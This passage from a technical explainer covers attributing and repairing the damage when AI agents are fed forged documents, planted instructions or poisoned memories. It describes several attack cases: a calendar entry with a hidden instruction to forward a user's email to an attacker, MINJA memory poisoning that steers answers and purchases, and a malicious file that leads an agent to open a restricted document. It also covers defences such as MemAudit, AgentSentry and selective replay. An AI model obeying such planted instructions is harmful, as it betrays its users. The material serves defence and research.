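*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) more directly estimates what a particular run would have produced with a different prompt. A language model picks each word partly at random, which a program can imitate by adding random noise to every candidate's score and choosing the highest total. The method reuses the noise from the original run with the edited prompt. This requires control over how the model samples words, and a different way of modeling the noise could give a different answer.

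### Two copies of the same false claim

Suppose the prompt also contains a forged email that confirms the account number. The payment rates might then look like this:

| Forged items in the prompt | Rate of payment |
|---|---|
| Invoice and email | 0.9 |
| Invoice only | 0.9 |
| Email only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Removing either item alone does not change the rate, but removing both lowers it by 0.8. An investigator who tested the items one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any influence. Philosophers call this kind of case *overdetermination*. The database result with the expression p + p′ is another example, because it remains as long as either row remains.

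The *Shapley value*, from game theory, divides the joint effect between the two items. The investigator starts with neither item, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Whether the invoice or the email comes first, the first item raises the rate by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Each item therefore gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the full effect.

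However, a Shapley value doesn't show how to repair the damage. Suppose instead that the agent pays at a rate of 0.9 only when it sees both items, and at 0.1 otherwise. Each item still gets 0.4, but now deleting either one would lower the rate to 0.1. Testing one item at a time would credit each with the full 0.8, for an impossible total of 1.6. Shah's tool estimates Shapley values to avoid this double counting. On a synthetic failure that required two bad steps, it gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, for a total close to the true 0.91.

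Recovery should therefore remove related items as a group. The investigator can gather everything that carries the false claim or derives from it, such as M1 and M3, and replace it all at once. Running the original and modified versions 20 times each takes 40 model calls, regardless of the group's size. By contrast, calculating exact Shapley values for ten items would require testing 1,024 combinations, or 20,480 calls at 20 runs each. If the action becomes rare after the group is replaced, the company can restore individual items that have independent support.

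If removing the group has no effect, another copy of the claim may remain elsewhere, possibly in the model itself if it learned the same claim in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes a rule that attributes an answer to the model's own knowledge when no single passage's removal makes the answer less likely. But two equally persuasive copies of a forged claim could produce the same pattern, and the rule would then misattribute the claim to the model's own knowledge.

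### Finding the responsible passages in a long prompt

After finding one forged document, an investigator may need to find others that contain the same claim. *Context attribution* is the search for the parts of a prompt that produced a given output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the passages that caused a statement, whether or not they support it.

ContextCite removes a random selection of sentences from the prompt and measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer without them. It repeats this with other selections, then fits a simple linear model that gives each sentence a score. Since most answers depend on only a few sentences, the method pushes most scores to zero and needs only a few trials. In one example it needed 32 model calls for a prompt with 98 sentences, about a third as many as removing each sentence in turn. The random selections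 also sometimes remove both copies of a repeated claim, which removing one sentence at a time never does.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches long prompts by narrowing down groups of passages. It splits the prompt into a few groups and estimates each group's Shapley value. It then keeps the highest-scoring groups, halves them and repeats until each contains one passage. Finding five passages among 200, with ten random orders in each round, takes six rounds and fewer than 600 model calls. Estimating every passage's Shapley value with the same number of orders would take 2,000 calls.

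The method was tested with Llama-3.1-8B in two settings. In the first, each long document contained five inserted copies of the same malicious instruction. In the second, five false texts per question were added to a large database, and the model answered from the 50 texts that a search returned. The table gives the range of results over three datasets in each setting. Precision is the share of selected passages that were malicious.

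| Method | Precision, planted instructions | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17–0.21 | 182–464 | 0.24–0.34 | 19–33 |
| Shapley values, estimated directly | 0.68–0.79 | 418–1,043 | 0.71–0.82 | 108–152 |
| ContextCite, 500 trials | 0.72–0.90 | 362–648 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–180 |
| Test each passage alone | 0.94–0.98 | 4–5 | 0.75–0.87 | about 2 |
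| TracLLM | 0.94–0.98 | 359–645 | 0.78–0.89 | 96–144 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because the model could still get the same answer from the other copies. The test that needs the least compute gives the model a single passage as its only context and measures how likely the original answer is. It did almost as well as TracLLM. It suits finding copies of a forged claim, since each copy is enough to produce the answer by itself. It fails when the answer depends on combining passages, as when one says that Alice is taller than Bob and another says that Bob is taller than Charlie.

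Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation this testing requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates one-at-a-time removal with a smaller substitute model, but the smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores match the original model's. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeated runs by having a model judge how well each source supports each point in the answer, so its scores measure support rather than influence.

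*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each word or word part from the prompt. The number of model calls needed depends on the acceptable error but not on the prompt's length. The paper also proves that no method in a broad class can do substantially better. The guarantee requires the model's output to change smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out, and the investigator needs access to the model's internals. The method still estimates the effect of removing one item at a time, so two copies of a claim would still mask each other's influence.

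### MemAudit: finding planted memories after the damage

In May, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, applied reruns to an agent's stored memories. MemAudit starts from a harmful output and the memories that the agent retrieved for it. It removes each of these memories in turn, runs the agent again and calculates

causal score = harm in the original output − harm in the output without the memory

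Harm is 1 if the attack achieved its goal and 0 if it didn't. MemAudit adds up the scores from all the harmful outputs. A second score measures how strongly a memory contradicts others on similar subjects. After putting both scores on a common scale, MemAudit ranks the memories by 0.6 times the causal score plus 0.4 times the contradiction score, and deletes the highest-ranked ones.

Tan and colleagues tested MemAudit against MINJA, the memory attack from the first section, in two settings. In one, planted memories were 20% of the store and made the agent give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions containing the word "food". In the other, they were 15% of the store and steered toothbrush shoppers to a particular brand. For comparison, Tan and colleagues deleted the same number of memories at random, by how often the agent retrieved them, or by how much they contradicted their neighbors.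 The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with three models, all of which are now old.

| Setting and model | Before | Random deletion | Most retrieved | Most contradictory | MemAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 10.0 |
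| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 | 69.2 | 78.3 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 67.7 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 77.7 | 66.2 | 79.1 | 0.0 |

MemAudit did much better than the alternatives, but 10% of attacks on questions still succeeded with DeepSeek. Elsewhere in the paper, Tan and colleagues report 0% for the same model and the same share of planted memories, and don't explain the difference.

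The results also depend on the balance between the two scores. With the causal score alone, 28% to 34% of attacks succeeded in the question setting and 46% to 48% in the shopping setting. When the causal score's weight was raised from 0.6 to 0.8, 19% to 29% of attacks succeeded in the question setting and 31% to 40% in the shopping setting. Since 0.6 was the best of the four weights tested on these same tasks, an operator facing an unfamiliar attack might do considerably worse. The success rates also don't show how many harmless memories MemAudit deleted.

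MemAudit works poorly when planted memories are common enough to support one another. When they made up 25% of the store in the question setting, between 40% and 70% of attacks still succeeded after the cleanup, depending on the model. In the shopping setting, where they made up 24%, between 80% and 87% succeeded. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one planted memory has little effect while others can still produce the same behavior, and that planted memories no longer look out of place once there are many of them. They suggest rolling back the whole store in such cases. An investigator who already knows that D is false can instead use the dependency graph to find its descendants and remove them together.

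The test requires one rerun per retrieved memory for each harmful output. In the question setting, the agent retrieved five memories at a time, so each harmful answer requires about five reruns. A shopping rerun takes more computation because it can run for up to 15 steps. In the shopping setting, MemAudit also repeated the memory search after each removal, so another planted memory could replace the one removed.

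### AgentSentry: testing before the agent acts

AgentSentry runs a similar test while the agent is working. Each time a tool returns content, AgentSentry compares what the agent would do next under four combinations of two choices. It either keeps the user's request or replaces it with a fixed question about whether the content is meant to control the agent, and it either keeps the content or removes the passages that the model has identified as instructions. It reuses recorded tool results and executes none of the proposed calls.

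In one test, a calendar entry contained a hidden instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. At its first two decisions, the agent proposed looking up a contact and creating an event, and it proposed the same actions when AgentSentry removed the instruction. At the third decision, the agent proposed reading the unread email, but it did not propose this when the instruction was removed. AgentSentry blocked that action, and the agent then finished the user's task.

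None of 949 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry on any of three older models, and AgentSentry intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Of a separate set of 96 attacks that unfolded over longer runs, 11 succeeded.

AgentSentry can often reuse earlier outputs, so it makes fewer than four extra calls at each decision. With Qwen3-Max, it raised the average number of model calls per task from 4.53 to 9.59 under attack and from 4.49 to 8.04 without an attack. It limits the number of calls by running each situation only once. A single run is enough to detect that a proposal has disappeared, but it can't measure a smaller change, such as a fall in the rate of payment from 0.9 to 0.7.

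AgentSentry would probably miss the forged invoice because it removes instructions but leaves factual claims in place. Zhang and colleagues also tested it against attacks designed to evade it. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two still succeeded, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. An investigator who knows which claim is false can make the same comparison by replacing that claim.

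### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

If asked why it made the payment, the agent would produce a new output, not a record of how it reached the original decision. Asking would take much less computation than running the agent again, but if D is still in the prompt, it can influence the explanation too. In session 2 of the original example, where D is absent, the agent could at best point to M1.

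In the TracLLM experiments, Wang and colleagues also asked the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to cite the passages behind its answer. Only 21% to 25% of the passages it cited were malicious when the documents contained planted instructions, compared with 61% to 74% when the database contained false texts. Llama-3.1-8B is small, and newer models may cite more accurately. However, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

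The agent's explanation can still suggest which passages to test first.

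## Influence functions and attribution inside the model

Replacing an input and running the agent again works only if the input, or something made from it, is in the prompt. But companies also *fine-tune* agents, training them further on examples such as logs of the agents' past work, and some agents store learned skills this way. Training changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to any prompt.

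Suppose the company in the example fine-tunes its agent on the logs of sessions 1 to 3 before anyone discovers the forged invoice, D. The agent may then give 4471 as the supplier's account in a session whose prompt contains neither D nor any note based on it. Deleting M1 and M3 would not prevent this. A dependency graph would not help much either. Every call uses the weights, so everything the agent does after the fine-tuning is reachable from D.

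The investigator now needs to estimate how the model would behave if it had been trained without D. This is called *training-data attribution*, and its best-known tool is the influence function.

### Deriving the formula

Training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss over *n* examples. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts example z. To see what z contributes, give it a small extra importance ε:

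θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which removes z from the training data.

Let g_z be the *gradient* of the loss on z, a list of slopes showing how that loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Let H be the *Hessian*, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. At a minimum the slopes of the total loss are all zero. Adding a little importance to z contributes slopes of ε g_z, and moving the weights by Δθ contributes about H Δθ. These have to cancel:

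H Δθ + ε g_z = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ g_z

For removal, ε = −1/n, which gives Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on some test output then gives the influence of z on that output:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

An investigator would use the false statement itself, such as "the supplier's account is 4471", as the test output. A positive result means training without z would have made the model less likely to produce that statement.

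### A case to check by hand

For example, a model with a single weight θ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z, the best θ is the mean, 4. If 10 is corrupted, the correct θ is the mean of the other three, 2, so the true change in θ from removing 10 is −2.

The gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts a change of ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5.

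The formula's estimate of −1.5 falls short of the true change, −2, because it uses the curvature of all four examples. Once 10 is removed, the other three supply only three quarters of that curvature, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives −2. For a mean of *n* numbers, the formula captures (n − 1)/n of the true change, so the gap shrinks as *n* grows.

Predicting a test loss adds another approximation. If the test value is 2, removing 10 lowers the loss from ½(4 − 2)² = 2 to 0. The formula multiplies the test gradient, 2, by −1.5 and predicts a fall of 3, to −1, which is impossible for a squared error.

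### From small networks to language models

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning. The main obstacle was the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million weights. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by computing only its effect on one gradient at a time. On an image network with 2,616 weights, they removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training without it. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86.

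They also used the method to debug a simple model that predicted which patients would return to hospital. The training data contained only four children, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model made many errors on other children. When they computed influence scores for one such error, each of those four children's records scored 30 to 40 times as high as the most influential of the remaining records.

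*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. It used the EK-FAC approximation, which builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. The paper studied models before fine-tuning, so its results concern what a model had learned to say, not why the finished assistant chose one response over another.

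### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers test an attribution method by retraining a model many times, each time leaving out a different random part of the data. They use rank correlation to compare the changes in loss the method predicted with the actual changes. A correlation of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

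*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using 400 retrained copies and 50 test items.

| Method | What it needs | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

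MAGIC does so much better because it avoids the shortcut in the formula. It works backward through every training step to calculate how each example's importance affected the final output. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reported a correlation of 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, after leaving out 1% of its fine-tuning data. The older methods it tested did no better than guessing.

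One MAGIC calculation scores every training example's influence on only one output, and it takes three to five times as much computation as the training. The company must also be able to repeat the training exactly, with the same starting weights and order of examples. The training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard setups need changes to meet this condition.

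Sharing calculations among many outputs saves computation but loses much of the accuracy. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights on 2,048 examples. With a separate calculation for each of 500 outputs, the correlation was 0.995. With 100 calculations shared among all 500, their best method reached 0.55, and with 50 it reached 0.39.

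Methods that need only the final weights can handle much larger models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses each training example's gradient so that later searches can reuse it. For a model with 32 billion weights, this takes a quarter of a second per example and shrinks the gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. At that rate, 100,000 training examples would take about seven hours on one processor and fill 12 GB.

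Retraining a model of that size hundreds of times would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues compared their rankings with EK-FAC's instead. The rankings agreed well, so the compression loses little. But EK-FAC predicted the effects of retraining poorly in the GPT-2 test, so the agreement is weak evidence that the top-ranked examples are the most influential.

An investigator who already knows which example is false may not need attribution. Retraining once without that example takes a third to a fifth of the computation of a single MAGIC calculation, and the company can then test the new model on any question. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that two training runs on the same data can produce different models, so comparing the old and new models requires some care. Attribution is more useful when retraining takes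 too much computation, or when the agent keeps giving a false answer and nobody knows which logs it learned the answer from.

### Searching for the example that taught a false fact

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of search in *Under the Influence*. They trained one set of small models on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that linked pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland. They then checked whether influence scores traced the facts that only the full model had learned back to the removed sentences.

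At best, 35% of the top ten results for a fact contained both names, and for a model trained on Wikipedia the best figure was 26%. With one of the methods on Wikipedia, 66% of the top results mentioned only one of the names. If larger models behave the same way, an investigator looking for the logs from which the agent learned the false account would mostly find harmless logs about the same supplier.

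An ordinary text search is a sensible first step. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. An account number is easy to search for because so few logs contain it. Influence scores might help where the harmful lesson, such as a habit of closing checks too early, has no distinctive wording.

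Repetition makes the search harder. If fifty logs contain the false account, the model predicts it well by the end of training, so each copy has a small loss and usually a small gradient. Removing any one copy would also change little. As with two forged documents in one prompt, the investigator has to treat the copies as a group.

### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) argued in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates depend too much on details of the network. In a very small network, their correlation with the results of retraining was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large weights, but 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower in deeper networks.

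This happens because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching the bottom of any of them. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reached a similarly negative conclusion for language models, and suggested that earlier successes probably came from the particular cases researchers had chosen.

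Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They call the quantity the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. It starts from the trained weights, θₛ, and finds new weights that minimize

(average change in predictions on the training data) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

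The middle term makes the model worse at predicting z. The other two keep its remaining predictions and its weights close to their original values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing the weights. Across five image networks, influence estimates correlated with the results of retraining from scratch at between −0.55 and 0.45, and with the PBRF at between 0.81 and 0.99. Each network had only 20 test deletions, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast is clear. Grosse and colleagues also used the PBRF to check their estimates.

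Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabeled examples. To reconstruct an incident, though, the company needs to know what an agent that had never trained on D would have done. The PBRF describes an agent that trained on D and then had its weights adjusted, so it is more useful for repairing the model than for working out which past decisions D changed.

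### Attention and gradients within one call

If D is in the prompt and the model has never trained on it, the investigator can instead examine the model's internal activity during the call. Through a mechanism called *attention*, a language model scores the earlier tokens as it produces each new one, and draws more information from those with higher scores. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses these scores to find the passages that contributed to an output, and reports significantly better results than earlier methods.

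Attention scores show where the model drew information from, but not how that information affected its decision. The model might attend closely to the account number in D because it looks suspicious, and then refuse to pay. The scores can also point to the wrong passage. After the first few layers, the model's internal record of one word contains information from other words, so attention to a harmless sentence can bring in content from D.

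Gradients can also measure a passage's effect, by showing how much the output would change if the model's representation of the passage changed slightly. This can be very different from the effect of removing the passage. Suppose the probability of a payment is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(8x − 2))

where x is 1 when D's claim is present and 0 when it is absent. The probability is 0.998 with the claim and 0.12 without it, so removing the claim lowers it by 0.88. But at x = 1 the slope is only 0.02, because the model is already almost certain. Judged by that slope, D would seem to hardly matter. Taking the slope of the score inside the exponent would avoid the problem here, but real networks are not this simple.

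### Causal tracing by patching activations

*Activation patching* changes the model's internal values directly. The values that a model computes while processing a prompt are called activations. To trace the effect of D on a payment, the investigator proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt with D and save its activations.
2. Run it on a matching prompt in which D's bank details are neutralized.
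3. Repeat the neutral run, but at one layer and position insert the saved activation from the run with D.
4. Measure how far the probability of the payment moves back toward its original value.

Suppose the probability is 0.9 with D and 0.1 with the neutral version, and that one patch raises it from 0.1 to 0.7. The patch restores

(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

or 75% of the effect. The activation at that point was therefore enough to carry most of D's influence on the decision.

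By then, the investigator has already made the comparison that matters for the blast radius, between the outcomes with and without D. Patching adds information about how the influence traveled inside the model, which could help when a removal test is ambiguous. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) points out that a removal test measures whether the answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the model relied on it internally. If the model would have given the same answer anyway, the test finds no influence, even if the model relied on the information. Patching can also miss this kind of reliance, because another copy of the claim may make up for the one the patch replaced.

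Patching works best when the two prompts line up token by token. This is manageable for a single decision but hard over a whole agent run, where the two versions soon diverge.

All these methods require access to the model's internals, and influence functions and gradients require its weights. A company that rents a closed model normally has no such access. It could run the same prompt through an open model, but the result would describe that model rather than the one it rents.

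Even full access would not establish the blast radius. An influence score predicts a change in loss, which doesn't show whether a particular payment would have gone to a different account. Attention and patching cover one call at a time, so they can't connect D to a payment in session 2 unless the investigator already knows that M1 links them. These methods can rank suspects, but the investigator still needs the dependency graph to connect sessions, and needs reruns to test whether an action would have changed.

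### Removing a corrupted example from the weights

The simplest repair is to restore the weights from before the fine-tuning. This is easy if the company stored the fine-tuning as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that it can detach. But the agent also loses everything useful it learned in that round.

Retraining without the false example keeps the useful lessons, and the company may not have to start from the beginning. If training took 10,000 steps and first used the example at step 8,000, the earlier steps don't depend on it. If the company has a checkpoint from just before step 8,000, it can repeat only about the last 2,000 steps.

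*Unlearning* aims to get a similar result without retraining, by adjusting the finished weights. The influence formula suggests one such adjustment:

new θ = θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ g_z

In the four-number example, this moves the estimate from 4 to 2.5, which removes three quarters of the effect of the corrupted 10. For a large network, approximating the Hessian adds further error. Ilyas and Engstrom hope that MAGIC will make near-perfect unlearning possible, but they did not test this. Their method predicts how a retrained model would perform but does not produce that model's weights.

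Attribution can help choose what to leave out when retraining. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on text related to a biosecurity test, then used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the test result. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they left out a random 10%.

Deleting every obvious statement of a fact from the training data may not stop a model from answering questions about it correctly. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the Wikipedia sentences that supported a set of facts, the model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Models can sometimes infer or guess such facts from related text, and the test's multiple-choice format made guessing easier. An arbitrary account number is much harder to guess, so removing all copies of it should work better.

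The training logs in the example contain several copies of the false account number. D appears in the log of session 1, M1 in session 2 and M3 in session 3, and the payment call repeats the number. Logs the agent has written since the fine-tuning may contain it too. The company should leave all of these logs out of the next training round until someone has checked them, or the agent could learn the false number again.

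After the repair, the company can ask the agent for the supplier's account in several wordings, with no notes in the prompt, and compare its answers with those of the model before fine-tuning. It should also ask about the delivery day, because the agent learned both the false account and the Tuesday deliveries from the same log.

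## Repairing an agent's memory

Stored notes are easier to repair than a model's weights, because people can read, delete or rewrite them one at a time. In the running example, the forged invoice, D, led to two bad notes. M1 gives the false account number, and M3, the weekly summary, combines that number with the delivery day. The company wants to remove the number from both notes without losing the delivery day or anything else the agent has learned.

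### Four ways to clean up after the invoice

Suppose the agent has written 200 unrelated notes since session 1, when it read D. The company has four options.

| Repair | False account | Delivery day | 200 later notes | Work to run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete D | Still in M1 and M3 | Kept | Kept | None |
| Full reset | Gone | Lost | Lost | None |
| Rollback | Gone | Lost unless rerun | Lost unless rerun | Every session from session 1 on |
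| Selective replay | Gone | Kept | Kept | The weekly job |

Deleting D leaves both bad notes in use. A full reset is safe, but it erases what the agent learned before the forgery. Rollback restores a copy of the store from just before session 1. The company can then recover the later notes by rerunning every session from session 1 onward without D, which takes many model calls. Selective replay removes M1 and M3 and reruns the weekly job with M2 as its only input. The new summary contains only the delivery day.

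Selective replay works best here, provided the company knows that M3 came from M1. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a rollback is complete when it covers all the descendants that investigators have discovered, not just the item first reported. By that standard, a repair can count as complete while an undiscovered copy of the false account is still in use.

### Why telling the agent is not enough

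Telling the agent that account 4471 is false may not be a lasting fix if the agent can still retrieve the corrupted memory. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested written corrections on agents with a planted memory, and the agents relapsed in every trial while that memory remained retrievable.

Storing the correction as a new note may not help much either. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), agents received a verified correction after they had written notes based on an old answer. Only a few notes fit into each prompt, and those earlier notes took up space the correction needed. The problem barely faded over time, even after the experimenters stopped the agents from writing new notes.

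Labeling the old note as invalid can also fail. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that keep outdated facts and mark them as revoked. None enforced the mark by default. Searches returned the revoked fact and ranked it above its replacement, and agents then acted on it. Shen and colleagues built a filter between the agent and its memory that withholds revoked facts.

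Agents are also bad at finding the fault themselves. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that put distorted values into an agent's memory. At the end of the conversation, 80% of them remained, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the distorted record. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the record seemed to support the answer.

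*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing the stored note works better than correcting the agent in conversation. The study looked at agents that save a user's doubtful claim and rely on it in a later chat, with no attacker involved. Editing the note reduced such failures from 36.3% to 30.3% with one agent program and from 37.9% to 31.6% with another. These reductions are modest, but many failures had nothing to do with memory. Across all the models, agents sided with the claim in 35.6% of runs even when they had saved nothing.

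The company could also ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting false memories in 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. Every agent then got the same neutral repair request, which didn't name the bad content. The agents removed the false content and kept every required harmless memory in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed this rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

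### Withdrawing notes and rerunning the steps that wrote them

Few researchers have worked on anything more systematic. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects. Although they searched specifically for work on recovery, they counted 27 works that offer any kind of rollback, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 restore an agent's notes, while others reverse half-finished workflows or outside effects. One paper they cite, *MEMOREPAIR*, measures how often recovery succeeds and the resources it requires after deletions and corrections, so their claim that none of the 435 works reports either measure after corruption is slightly too strong.

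A clear example of selective replay comes from *Selective Revocation and Replay* (Uyar, 2026). The method needs a log that lists the parents of every stored item, and it assumes that someone has already identified the bad source. It then works as follows:

1. Follow the recorded links forward from the source and withdraw every stored note or summary that descends from it.
2. Find the steps that wrote the withdrawn items, and work out whether their inputs can be cleaned.
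3. Rerun those steps with clean inputs.
4. If some step's inputs cannot be cleaned, restore a checkpoint from before the corruption and rerun everything after it.

Uyar tested this on eight tasks, each with four sessions. The agent encountered the malicious file in the first session and gathered harmless facts in the second. After the repair, the third session tested whether the attack still worked, and the fourth tested whether the agent recalled facts it should have remembered. A fixed set of rules replaced the language model so that every run was repeatable. The table shows the results for attacks with openly malicious instructions.

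| Repair | Attack still works | Benign facts kept | Extra calls, separate notes | Extra calls, running summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Delete source, full reset, or withdraw only | No | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Rollback and rerun | No | 0.75 | 17 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 | 17 |

Deleting the source stopped the attack here because Uyar's version discards all the state carried over from earlier sessions, which is much more than D alone. Withdrawing the descendants without rerunning anything also lost every benign fact, so the benefit of selective replay comes from the rerun.

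The call counts understate the relative difference between the two methods that kept benign facts. Even the unrepaired agent made eight extra calls, presumably to run the last two sessions. If so, the repair itself took one call with selective replay and nine with rollback.

When the agent kept a single running summary instead of separate notes, selective replay always fell back to rollback, so it saved nothing. This is probably because each version of a running summary builds on the one before, so every version after the attack has a contaminated input. An agent can avoid this by storing fewer summaries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) proposes that agents write general lessons only when a task needs them and discard them afterward. The agent still keeps records of its runs, which can also contain errors.

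Uyar also ran two of the tasks three times each with a real model, the small and now old Qwen2.5 14B. In the travel task, a malicious file told the agent to consult a restricted document for reimbursement questions. The agent stored that instruction along with a harmless fact about contractors' meal limits. Without repair, it later opened the restricted document. After selective replay withdrew four items and reran two writing steps, the agent used the public travel policy and still knew the meal limit. Across both tasks, the attack succeeded in all six unrepaired runs, while all six repaired runs avoided it and kept the harmless information.

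The method comes with a proof that the repaired memory doesn't depend on the bad source. The proof assumes that the log is complete and that each step always gives the same output for the same inputs, but language models often break the second assumption. The agent in these tests could only search and read local files. Attacks with less obvious instructions often faded even without a repair, so they were too weak to be a useful test.

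### Choosing what to rebuild

In a large memory store, some of the withdrawn notes may not be worth the model calls needed to rebuild them. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, treat the choice as an optimization problem. Their method has four steps:

1. Withdraw the false item and all its descendants at once, so that the agent can't use them while the repair is under way.
2. Work out how to rebuild each descendant. Software can recompute a stored calculation, for instance, and a model can rewrite a summary from the sources that are still valid. Anything that has lost the sources it needs stays withdrawn.
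3. Choose which descendants to rebuild.
4. Rebuild them in order, test each one, and return only those that pass to the agent's memory.

For the third step, each item *i* has a value wᵢ and a rebuilding cost cᵢ. The method picks the set of items with the highest total of

wᵢ − λcᵢ

where λ sets how much the company cares about cost. An item can be in the set only if every affected item it needs is in the set too.

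Suppose the supplier sends its real account number, so the company can correct M1 instead of dropping it. Rebuilding M1 has a net value of −1, because the agent rarely uses it alone. Rebuilding M3 has a net value of +3 but requires M1. Rebuilding a quarterly report, R, has a net value of −2 and requires M3. If the company judged M1 alone, it would reject M1 and then be unable to rebuild M3. The best choice is to rebuild M1 and M3 but not R, for a total net value of +2.

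With thousands of items, nobody could compare every combination, but the problem has the same form as a *minimum cut* problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. The aim is to stop all flow through a network of pipes, from a start to an end, by cutting pipes with the smallest total capacity. In the example, a pipe of capacity 3 runs from the start to M3, a pipe of capacity 1 runs from M1 to the end, and a pipe of capacity 2 runs from R to the end. Pipes that can't be cut run from each item to the items it depends on, so from M3 to M1 and from R to M3. The minimum cut is the pipe from M1 to the end, which has capacity 1. M3 and M1 are still connected to the start, so these are the items to rebuild, and their net value is 3 − 1 = 2.

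Zhao and colleagues tested the method on records of tool use and long-term memory. It rebuilt more than 91% as many items as trying to rebuild everything did, while using 57% to 76% of the resources. But most of the withdrawn memory stayed out of use. The method restored between 5.1% and 45.1% of the descendants that seemed repairable, depending on the data and the type of change. The lowest figure was for deletions in the long-term memory data, where many items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source.

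Six existing memory systems, run on the same records, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent after a source was deleted, corrected or replaced. MEMOREPAIR left 0%, but that result was guaranteed by the test's assumption that the log was complete, because the method withdraws everything the log connects to the source.

When Zhao and colleagues removed links from the log at random, exposure rose quickly:

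| Links missing | Affected items still available |
|---|---|
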